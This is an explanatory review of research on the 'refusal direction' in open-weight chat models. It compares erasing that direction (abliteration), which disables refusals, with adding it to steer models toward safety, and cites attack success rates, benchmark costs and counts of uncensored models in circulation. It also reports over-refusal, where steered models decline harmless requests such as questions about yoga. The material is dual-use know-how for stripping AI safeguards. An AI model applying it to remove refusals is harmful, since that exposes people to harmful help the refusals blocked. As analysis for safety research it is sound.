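# Why Removing Refusal Is More Reliable Than Steering Language Models Toward Safety

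## Refusal, activation directions and the two interventions compared

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it to answer requests and to refuse some, mostly those that look harmful. In many open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, refusal depends to a surprising degree on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Erasing that direction makes the model answer most harmful requests and only slightly lowers its scores on ordinary tests. Strengthening the direction to make the model safer has weaker and less predictable effects.

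If one direction controls refusal, one would expect to be able to use it to increase refusal as well as reduce it. Whether this works depends partly on simple linear algebra and partly on how researchers count refusals, so both need explaining first.

### How safety training produces refusals

Developers teach refusal after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They train the model on example requests paired with the replies they want (supervised fine-tuning), or have people rate its replies and train it to produce more like the highly rated ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

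Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, analyzed the replies in a published set of safety examples. Most began with a stock apology and statement that the model cannot help, followed by a rationale. They trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. When trained on refusals with both parts, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. It also answered only 39% of the prompts in XSTest-Safe, which sound dangerous but are harmless, like a question about how to blow up a balloon. When trained on rationales alone, it answered 71% of XSTest-Safe and still only 2% of AdvBench, but its compliance on another harmful set rose from 2% to 6%. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statement ties refusal to the surface wording of a prompt.

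A few hundred examples with near-identical openings can teach a model to refuse, but can also make it tend to refuse requests it should answer. Such a uniform habit could plausibly leave a compact trace inside the model.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

While a model processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each token at each layer. That list is the token's activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the list starts as an embedding, which encodes the token itself. Each layer then reads the list, computes something from it and from the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the result. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

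final activation = embedding + Δh₁ + Δh₂ + … + Δh_L

where Δh₁ is the contribution of layer 1, and so on up to the last layer, L. The model then converts the final sum into a probability for each possible next token. Since layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it. An outside edit to the stream travels onward in the same way.

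An activation, as a list of d numbers, is also a point in a space of d dimensions. The working assumption in this literature is that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The dot product r·x measures how far, where x is the activation and r is a vector of length one pointing along the direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026), a study of image models, treats an activation as a combination of many such directions and notes that a large model may learn more directions than it has dimensions. In that case the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so an edit along one disturbs some of the others.

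The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Run the model on n harmful and m harmless prompts, record the activations, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful) − (1/m) Σ x(harmless)

The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves their average difference. That difference is not guaranteed to be refusal, since harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in subject and tone. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to find a direction whose removal stops thirteen chat models from refusing, but they concede that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

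There is still a good argument for the method. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, considered pairs of activations, one from a reply that shows the wanted behaviour (h₊) and one from a reply that does not (h₋). They proved that the mean of the differences h₊ − h₋ is the fixed vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². But as they point out, the best shift on average can still be a poor one for a particular input. This matters for safety because an attacker can choose the input.

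### Adding a vector and erasing a direction

From here on r has length one, which takes only a division of the vector above by its own length. Activation addition moves every activation a fixed distance a along the direction:

x′ = x + a·r

Directional ablation measures how far each activation already reaches along the direction and subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Researchers call the added vector a steering vector. Ablation can also be done by permanently editing the weights. Practitioners call this abliteration, and it is mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction at run time.

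To illustrate how the two interventions differ, suppose a harmful prompt's activation has a value of 5 along the refusal direction and a harmless prompt's has a value of 1.

| Component along r | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 1 |
| Addition with a = 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |

Addition has moved the harmless prompt to the value the harmful one had before, so the model may well refuse it. The gap between the two prompts is still 4, and the model is no better at distinguishing them. A smaller dose might help. For example, if a jailbreak (a prompt written to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse) had lowered the harmful request to 2, a small addition could raise it back into the range where the model refuses while leaving the harmless prompt just below that range. Whether any dose does this, and how wide the range of such doses is, depends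 on the prompts. Ablation requires no choice of dose. It sets every prompt to the same value, so later layers can no longer use r to distinguish harmful from harmless.

The two standard interventions are also not exact opposites, because they act on different numbers of layers. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at one layer but erase the direction at all of them. Later layers may amplify, distort or cancel the added vector, but they cannot restore a direction that is erased at every layer.

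Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, criticise both addition and ablation. Addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so adding the same amount produces different behaviour on different prompts. Ablation assumes that zero means "no refusal", but in the table above ordinary harmless prompts have a value of 1. This error is usually small, but in RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, it was large enough that ablation turned the output into nonsense. They instead set the component to its average value on harmless prompts, then add a chosen amount. With that correction, RWKV wrote coherent text again, and across ten models the method controlled refusal more consistently than addition did. Removal can therefore fail too, and some of the trouble with addition comes from its crude formula.

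### What the tests count

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines, and it means little until one knows which prompts. On harmful prompts a high rate is good. On harmless ones it is over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two failures as probabilities:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe reply | harmful prompt)

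Across 21 open-weight models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe replies to harmful ones (r = −0.03). In one test, Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. A model's overall readiness to refuse is therefore poor evidence of its safety. When someone is trying to defeat the refusals, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

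Researchers run capability benchmarks before and after an edit to see whether it has damaged the rest of the model. Common ones are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods). These benchmarks are a coarse check, and Arditi and colleagues call each of their measures of coherence flawed in some way.

Researchers also need a way to decide whether a reply is a refusal. The simpler method is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". The other is to have a second language model, called a judge model, read and classify the reply. Arditi and colleagues used both and give examples where the two disagree. One edited model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, a harmless reply that contained no refusal phrase. Another began with a refusal but then gave harmful help, and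 a phrase search would still count that reply as a refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has a separate category, partial refusal, for replies that fall between declining and complying.

Measured attack success can depend heavily on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same outputs, and attack success for ablation on Llama-3-8B ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%. Phrase matching gave 83.1%, lower than six of the seven other evaluators. One likely reason is that its list includes "never" and "is not", which also appear in compliant text. On a different attack, OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some judges are more accurate. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 94.8% agreement between its main judge and human raters on 97 replies, and in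 all five disagreements the judge had counted a safe reply as a successful attack.

Wan and colleagues found that ablation scored at least 58 points higher than a well-known prompt-based attack under every evaluator they tried, so the large effect of removing refusal does not depend on the choice of evaluator. But changing the evaluator can shift attack success by thirty points, so a defence's apparent ten-point reduction may depend on which one is used.

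### Three parties with different powers

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can edit the model's activations as it runs and add other safeguards around it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a classifier that screens requests, the model's written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifier in front of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so a single refusal rate for that system would mostly measure the classifier.

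A user who only sends prompts cannot apply either intervention but can write jailbreaks. The developer's steering has to withstand all of them.

A person who has the weights can edit the model directly and leave out anything the developer added, including the system prompt, which is the standing instructions placed before each conversation. After ablation, Arditi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 22.6% for Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. This person can also leave out a steering vector that the developer adds at run time. Steering can therefore protect a model only against people who do not have the weights, so part of the advantage of removal comes from access and does not depend on the geometry inside the model.

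### The claim under examination

The claim is that, in open-weight chat models, erasing the refusal direction disables refusal more reliably than steering along it makes the model safer. A safer model here must refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of zero.

Plain addition tends to move the model towards that useless solution. In *OPIUM* (2026), a refusal vector cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless prompts answered also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B both fell less, attack success from 25.3% to 15.3% and harmless prompts answered from 43.7% to 39.0%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal rise together as steering gets stronger, across all the strengths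 and directions tested.

Steering a model toward safety has to meet a harder standard than removing its refusals. A safer model needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even when an attacker may have disguised them, whereas a model without refusals should answer both and does not need to make that distinction. The two interventions would therefore differ somewhat in reliability even if the direction gave perfect control over refusal.

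Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, looked for an asymmetry that does not come from how refusal is measured. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a question with two possible answers, told it either to answer or to withhold the answer, and then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying from the answering run at a single token position made the model give the withheld answer every time. The reverse copy produced no explicit refusals at one position, and it took three positions to bring them to 84%. When the model was told to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, the edits worked in both directions, so the asymmetry does not apply to instructions in general.

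Liu and colleagues also tried adding the average difference between the two runs. Adding it at a modest strength cut the model's answer rate from 100% to 0%, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at four times that strength. In between, the model often neither answered nor explicitly refused.

The models were instructed to refuse quiz questions, which is quite different from being trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the checks on harmful prompts were few and uneven. Results from larger models in the same family, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also go against the simple version of the claim. In those models, the average difference was just as concentrated along one direction, but neither adding nor removing that direction changed behaviour much.

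## Thirteen chat models that stop refusing when one direction is removed

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open-weight chat models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), 01.AI's Yi (6 and 34 billion), Google's Gemma (2 and 7 billion), and Meta's Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). Gemma and Llama learned to refuse from ratings of replies, while Qwen and Yi learned from example replies, so a result that holds in all thirteen is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. However, all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

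### Choosing one direction for each model

Difference-in-means produces many vectors for each model, one for every layer and for every token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues needed a measure of refusal that did not require the model to write out full replies. They added up the probability P that the model gives to the stock openings of a refusal and converted it to log-odds:

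refusal metric = log( P / (1 − P) )

A value of 0 means a 50% probability of refusal, 2.2 means about 90%, and −2.2 means about 10%.

They then tested every candidate in three ways on prompts that they had not used to compute it. They erased the direction and measured how far refusal fell on harmful prompts, then added the vector and measured how far refusal rose on harmless prompts. They also measured how much erasing the direction changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. From these results, they chose the candidate that left the least refusal after erasure, provided that adding it raised the average refusal metric on harmless prompts above 0 and that erasing it changed the next-token probabilities on those prompts only a little. They excluded directions so close to the model's output that erasing them might only block the first word of a refusal.

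This procedure favours removal because it picks the direction that best suppresses refusal, while the direction's ability to produce refusal only has to meet a minimum threshold. The scores of the chosen directions are consistent with this. After erasure, the average metric on harmful prompts lay between −4.2 and −14.4, so even in the most resistant model the odds of a refusal were about 1 to 70. After addition, the average on harmless prompts ranged from 7.7 in Llama-3 8B down to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, where the odds of a refusal were barely better than even, and seven of the thirteen models scored below 2. Choosing the vector for its ability to produce refusal might remove some of that unevenness.

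Arditi and colleagues also used the same metric to filter the data, dropping harmful prompts that a model was inclined to answer and harmless prompts that it was inclined to refuse. This makes sense for finding a clean direction, but it leaves out the borderline requests that a safety measure would have to handle well.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) still picks its steering vectors by how well they bypass and induce refusal, as the 2024 study did. However, it tests the bypass by subtracting the vector, whereas the 2024 study erased the direction.

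### Erasing the direction, then adding it

Arditi and colleagues tested removal on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm, from fraud to physical violence. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Erasing the direction lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe replies across the thirteen models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share labelled safe by Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, fell from 97% to 15%. Some replies therefore neither refused nor contained anything harmful. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each percentage is at most 5 points, so sampling noise cannot account for drops this large.

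The opposite test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, and added the vector at its full original length. Since that length is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, an average harmless prompt ended up about as far along the direction as an average harmful one. The models then refused ordinary requests. When Gemma 7B was asked for three benefits of yoga, it replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. When asked for a list of present continuous verbs, it refused, saying this would be illegal and unethical.

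*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the test and again found that adding a difference-in-means vector induced refusal in every model it covered. A vector found by numerical optimisation did slightly better in most of them.

Adding the direction reliably produces refusal, so the ability to produce refusal does not explain the difference between removal and steering toward safety. In both studies, addition made models refuse prompts that gave them no reason to, so every one of those refusals was a mistake. The addition test shows that the direction can trigger refusal, but leaves open whether triggering it makes a model safer. The plain harmful prompts could not have answered that question either, because the unmodified models already refused nearly all of them. A safety benefit could only appear on harmful requests that the model currently answers, and the study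 did not try addition on those.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because erasing it prevents refusal and adding it causes refusal. Later work disputes whether it is the only such direction, and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites evidence that refusal occupies several dimensions.

The edited Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so the edit had not simply blocked the words. When the researchers listed five requests and asked which it would accept and which it would reject, it sorted them exactly as the original model did, though it gave incoherent reasons. This was one question to one model, but it suggests that a model can lose the refusal behaviour and still describe it fairly accurately.

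The direction also seems to exist before safety training. In four model families, the researchers ran harmful and harmless prompts through the base model, the version before chat training. Harmful prompts already produced activations with a large component along the chat model's refusal direction, and harmless ones did not, even though base models do not refuse harmful requests by default. The researchers suggest that safety training connects this existing representation to refusal. That connection could be easy to cut without disturbing much else.

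### HarmBench, with and without a system prompt

Arditi and colleagues ran a stricter test on HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks. They wrote the ablation permanently into the weights, gave the models 159 harmful requests, and used HarmBench's classifier to determine whether each attack had succeeded. The benchmark's rules call for each model's default system prompt, but the researchers also ran the edited models without one, as anyone with the weights could.

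| Attack success rate (%) | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In Qwen, the edit worked about equally well with and without the system prompt. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, it matched GCG, an attack that searches for a new nonsense string for each request. GCG succeeded 79.5% of the time on the smaller model and 83.5% on the larger. In Llama-2, the system prompt made a large difference. With it, the edit did worse than GCG, which succeeded on 28% to 36% of requests.

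The content of the default prompts does not seem to explain much of this difference. Llama-2's prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's only calls it a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% at 7 billion parameters and from 84.3% to 78.0% at 14 billion. They then tried twelve system prompts on each of the two 7-billion-parameter models. Attack success averaged 30.0% for Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system prompts, but the researchers say that confirming this would take a more systematic study.

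The Llama-2 results complicate the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. Erasing the direction removed the default habit of refusing in all six models, but Llama-2 could still follow written instructions to be careful. With a paragraph of such instructions in its input, the 70-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 4.4% even with the direction erased everywhere. The HarmBench classifier looks for harmful help, so this figure doesn't separate refusals from harmless evasions.

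### What the edit costs

Arditi and colleagues compared the edited and original models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and ARC (a set of science questions). The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

| Change after the edit | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
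| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, most changes are too small to distinguish from noise, and about as many are gains as losses. Qwen 7B did worst of the thirteen models, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. The tests left out the chat format that the models normally receive, following the practice of a public leaderboard at the time. That is reasonable for a before-and-after comparison, but it is not how people normally use the models.

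TruthfulQA scores fell in all thirteen models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and about 3 on average. Arditi and colleagues think this is because the benchmark's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to what a model might refuse. In one of their examples, a question assumes that the government is hiding the truth about alien spacecraft. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited model called it an eternal question and offered reasons why a government might keep quiet. Neither reply is a refusal in the usual sense, so the direction seems to affect how readily a model contradicts the user as well as whether it declines. Later measurements of lost capability vary widely, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes large differences between the tools that people use for the edit.

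### Two ways of removing refusal

The study describes directional ablation as more surgical than activation addition, but the appendices show that both interventions in this comparison removed refusal. Arditi and colleagues either erased the direction or subtracted the difference-in-means vector, which is activation addition with a minus sign, and asked which did less damage. The comparison is therefore not direct evidence that removing refusal works better than adding it.

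Subtraction disabled refusal about as well as erasure. In Llama-3 8B, both left refusal phrases in 1% of replies, and Llama Guard 2 labelled 16% of replies safe after subtraction and 15% after erasure. The two methods differed in their effect on ordinary text. The researchers measured cross-entropy loss on web text, Alpaca replies, and the unedited models' own replies to 100 Alpaca instructions. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a higher loss means worse prediction.

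On a model's own replies, subtraction roughly doubled the loss or more in all thirteen models, while erasure raised it by at most 36% and usually by much less. In Gemma 7B, for example, the loss was 0.20 originally, 0.23 after erasure and 0.66 after subtraction. Subtraction also gave a higher loss than erasure on web text in every model. Results on the Alpaca replies were mixed, and subtraction gave a slightly lower loss than erasure in four of the five Llama models.

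The damage probably occurs because harmless prompts already have a low value along the direction. Subtracting a fixed amount pushes them far below the model's normal range, whereas erasing the direction moves them only slightly.

The comparison does not measure the effect of adding the vector to make a model refuse more, so it cannot support the claim that steering toward safety does more damage than removal. But if a constant push in one direction disables refusal about as well as erasure does, the weakness of safety steering cannot come merely from its use of a constant push. Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on harmful examples, after which none of its replies contained a refusal phrase and Llama Guard 2 labelled only 8% as safe. Three quite different interventions all removed refusal, which suggests that removing it is easy.

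### A suffix that makes harmful prompts look harmless

Some jailbreaks append an adversarial suffix to a request. The suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that an algorithm finds by trial and error. Arditi and colleagues generated 100 of these suffixes for Qwen 1.8B and found one that worked on a wide range of harmful requests.

They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the effect of appending any text. At each layer they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, which is their dot product after scaling both to length one. The similarity was high for the plain requests and for those with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix it dropped to roughly the level of harmless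 instructions.

The researchers then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Normally these eight attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix added, their attention moved to the suffix, and they wrote much less along the refusal direction.

This result comes from a single suffix on the smallest of the thirteen models, and the researchers say they had trouble finding others that worked across prompts and models. They also note a conflict with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that such suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can hold if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, which later experiments test directly. The suffix result also suggests a problem for steering, because the refusal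 direction may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the cases where steering is most needed.

### A worked example of the threshold

In an invented example, a model refuses whenever the component of an activation along r exceeds 5. Within each group of prompts, this component is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 2 for harmless prompts, 8 for plainly harmful prompts, and 3 for harmful prompts disguised by a jailbreak. The table gives the share of each group that the model refuses.

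| Intervention | Harmless (mean 2) | Plainly harmful (mean 8) | Disguised harmful (mean 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| Erase the component | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Add 1 | 2.3% | nearly 100% | 15.9% |
| Add 2.5 | 30.9% | nearly 100% | 69.1% |
| Add 4 | 84.1% | nearly 100% | 97.7% |

Erasure sets every component to 0, below the refusal threshold of 5, so the model refuses nothing, however the groups overlap and however the attacker disguised a request. Subtraction also works in this example. Subtracting 6 moves the plainly harmful prompts to an average of 2, and the model then refuses only 0.1% of them. Subtracting 10 would work at least as well. Any large enough subtraction disables refusal, but subtracting 6 or 10 also moves harmless prompts to −4 or −8, values at which the model has never operated.

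Addition has no comparable range of good doses. At a dose of 1, the model refuses only about 2% of the harmless requests but also only 16% of the disguised harmful ones. At 2.5, it refuses about 69% of the disguised requests and 31% of the harmless ones. At 4, it refuses nearly 98% of the disguised requests and 84% of the harmless ones. Addition barely helps on the plainly harmful prompts because the model already refused them.

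The reason is a line of algebra. After someone adds a, the model refuses when

x + a > 5, which is the same as x > 5 − a

Adding a constant to every prompt's score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that constant. With a threshold of 5, adding 2.5 is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 2.5, and adding 4 to lowering it to 1. The groups overlap as much as before.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, has standard measures for this. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply them to refusal. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Let z(p) convert a share p into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.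 Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ]

The quantity d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate the two groups. The criterion c measures its general reluctance to refuse, and a lower value means that it refuses more readily. For the disguised and harmless prompts in the example, z(H) = a − 2 and z(FA) = a − 3, which gives

d′ = 1 and c = 2.5 − a

Addition shifts c by the amount added and leaves d′ unchanged. If disguised harmful requests and harmless requests are equally common, the model's accuracy peaks at only 69%, when a = 2.5 and c = 0. In practice, harmless requests are far more common. If one request in a thousand were a disguised harmful one, adding 2.5 would make the model refuse about 308 harmless requests and catch an average of 0.7 harmful ones per thousand requests.

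Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern when they changed the system prompt, which is another way of pushing a model towards refusal on every request. They tested thirteen models, ten of them open-weight. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all thirteen models. Making the instructions more explicit, with a fallback rule for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and left d′ almost unchanged (2.36 before, 2.41 after). The type of prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect on d′. The measurements are rough, because a language model classified the replies and agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a sample, and the three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

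*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the closest measurement of steering itself. Each of eleven refusal-related vectors was added to three models, which were then scored on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model got exactly half right. After steering, accuracy was between 47.5% and 53.5] in all 33 combinations. This agrees with the example but is weak evidence for it, because most of the doses were strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything. A model that refuses everything scores 50% on such a set regardless of its activations.

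The assumptions of normal distributions and equal spreads affect only the percentages. A constant shift moves the groups together, so it cannot change how they overlap, whatever their shapes. Making the push proportional to the component, so that it is larger for prompts further along the direction, would not help either, because the prompts would stay in the same order.

A more serious simplification is that the component along r alone decides refusal, through one sharp threshold shared by all prompts. In a real model, the later layers also read many other directions and may respond to the added vector differently on different prompts, so steering could improve the separation somewhat or make it worse. The assumption also overstates how well removal works. The edited Llama-2 models clearly had another way to avoid harmful replies, since they did so when a system prompt told them to. Setting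 the component to 0 can also disrupt a model, as it did in Marshall and colleagues' recurrent network, which produced incoherent output.

The disguised prompts' average of 3 is also a guess, and perhaps too high. In the suffix experiment on Qwen 1.8B, disguised requests were about as similar to the refusal direction as harmless ones. In the example, that would put their average near 2 and d′ near zero, so the model would refuse disguised and harmless requests at about the same rate at every dose. Telling them apart would then require information from another direction or from an earlier point in the model's processing.

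## Modified models in circulation: how well removal works and what it costs

Arditi and colleagues edited thirteen models and checked the results. Since then, more than a thousand accounts have published models with weakened or missing refusals. Later studies have measured how often such models answer harmful requests and what else the edits change, with more mixed findings than the 2024 results.

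### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched it for words such as "uncensored" in model names, tags and descriptions, and found 8,608 repositories (download pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. By 9 September 2025 these had received 43.1 million downloads, excluding 837 repositories without download figures, while a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. One person may download the same model several times, so the total is not a count of users.

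*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a newer count by 10a Labs, used a language model to sort 17,727 candidate repositories and kept 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and the rest were merged models and training data. 10a Labs rejected 30% of its candidates, so a plain keyword search like Sokhansanj's, which included the term "roleplay", probably catches some models with intact refusals. A third count, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 modified models among more than 700,000 language models. The three counts use different definitions, so the differences between them are not evidence of growth.

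In the 10a Labs data, people published about 89 new original modified models a month until late 2025, when a tool that automates refusal removal appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, mostly on other people's accounts, so deleting the original does not make the model unavailable.

These counts do not separate directional ablation from other ways of removing refusals, such as fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance or merging it with another modified model. The totals show demand for models without refusals, but they are poor evidence of how well any one method works.

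### How often they answer

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, covering fraud, disinformation and other harms. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. On requests for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. GPT-5 classified the replies, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with the researcher on whether a reply complied 99.7% of the time.

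Noise cannot explain the 60-point gap in compliance between the modified and unmodified models. The average modified model still failed to comply with one request in five, and compliance varied between modified models with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to modify. The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of models, because the two groups were not matched pairs and one of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four complied with 18% or fewer.

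Sokhansanj infers that people can remove refusals without making a model less capable, because only 3.2% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense. But the study did not test mathematics, and a model can get worse at it while still writing fluent replies.

### What the edit costs on benchmarks

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Richard Young, December 2025) tested four publicly available tools for removing refusal on sixteen chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Not every tool worked on every model, and complete scores from before and after the edit exist for only three models and three tools. The table gives the change in score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, in percentage points.

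| Model (score before the edit) | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B (44.6%) | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B (48.5%) | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5 9B (70.9%) | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of these changes are hard to distinguish from zero. With tool A, however, Yi lost more than a quarter of its correct answers, about three times the worst GSM8K loss in the 2024 study. On MMLU and a test of common sense, none of the three tools lowered scores by more than 0.8 points on average.

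Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the model, but also notes that multi-step arithmetic is fragile, because a small early error can spoil the final answer. If so, any disturbance to the model would show up in GSM8K scores first, whether or not it was related to refusal. The benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The main results of the comparison between tools include refusal counts only for tool A, so tools B and C may look gentler partly because they removed less refusal. In the eight models that Young examined most closely, tool A left between 2 and 54 refusals per 100 harmful prompts. The model with 2 was Zephyr 7B, which probably refused little to begin with because its developers had not made safety a goal of its training.

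Young also measured how much tool A changed each model's replies to harmless prompts. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probability P(i) that the original model gave to each possible first token i with the probability Q(i) that the edited model gave:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

Suppose only two tokens were possible and the original model gave the first a probability of 90%. If the edited model gave it 80%, the divergence would be about 0.04. For the divergence to reach 1.6, the edited model would have to give the first token about 12%, nearly reversing the original probabilities.

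DeepSeek 7B had a divergence of 0.04 and 16 refusals left. Qwen2.5 7B and StableLM-2 12B had divergences above 1.6 and kept the most refusals, 42 and 54. In those two models, the edit disturbed ordinary replies and still left much of the refusal in place. Across all eight models, the correlation between divergence and remaining refusals was 0.87, but without Qwen and StableLM it is only about 0.3.

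The refusal counts, which come from phrase matching, are probably too high. When Young checked 900 replies with a trained classifier, the share that did not refuse rose from 72.2% to 95.7%, mainly because edited models often gave a warning and then answered anyway. Each model was also edited only once, and a second study shows how much results can vary between runs.

### Older and newer releases

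Some practitioners report that removing a refusal direction works less well on recent models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), Young compared an older and a newer release from each of four families: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Mistral Small. These models had 22 to 32 billion parameters. Young also compared a fifth, smaller pair from Qwen. An automatic classifier counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts, almost none of which were in the data used to edit the models.

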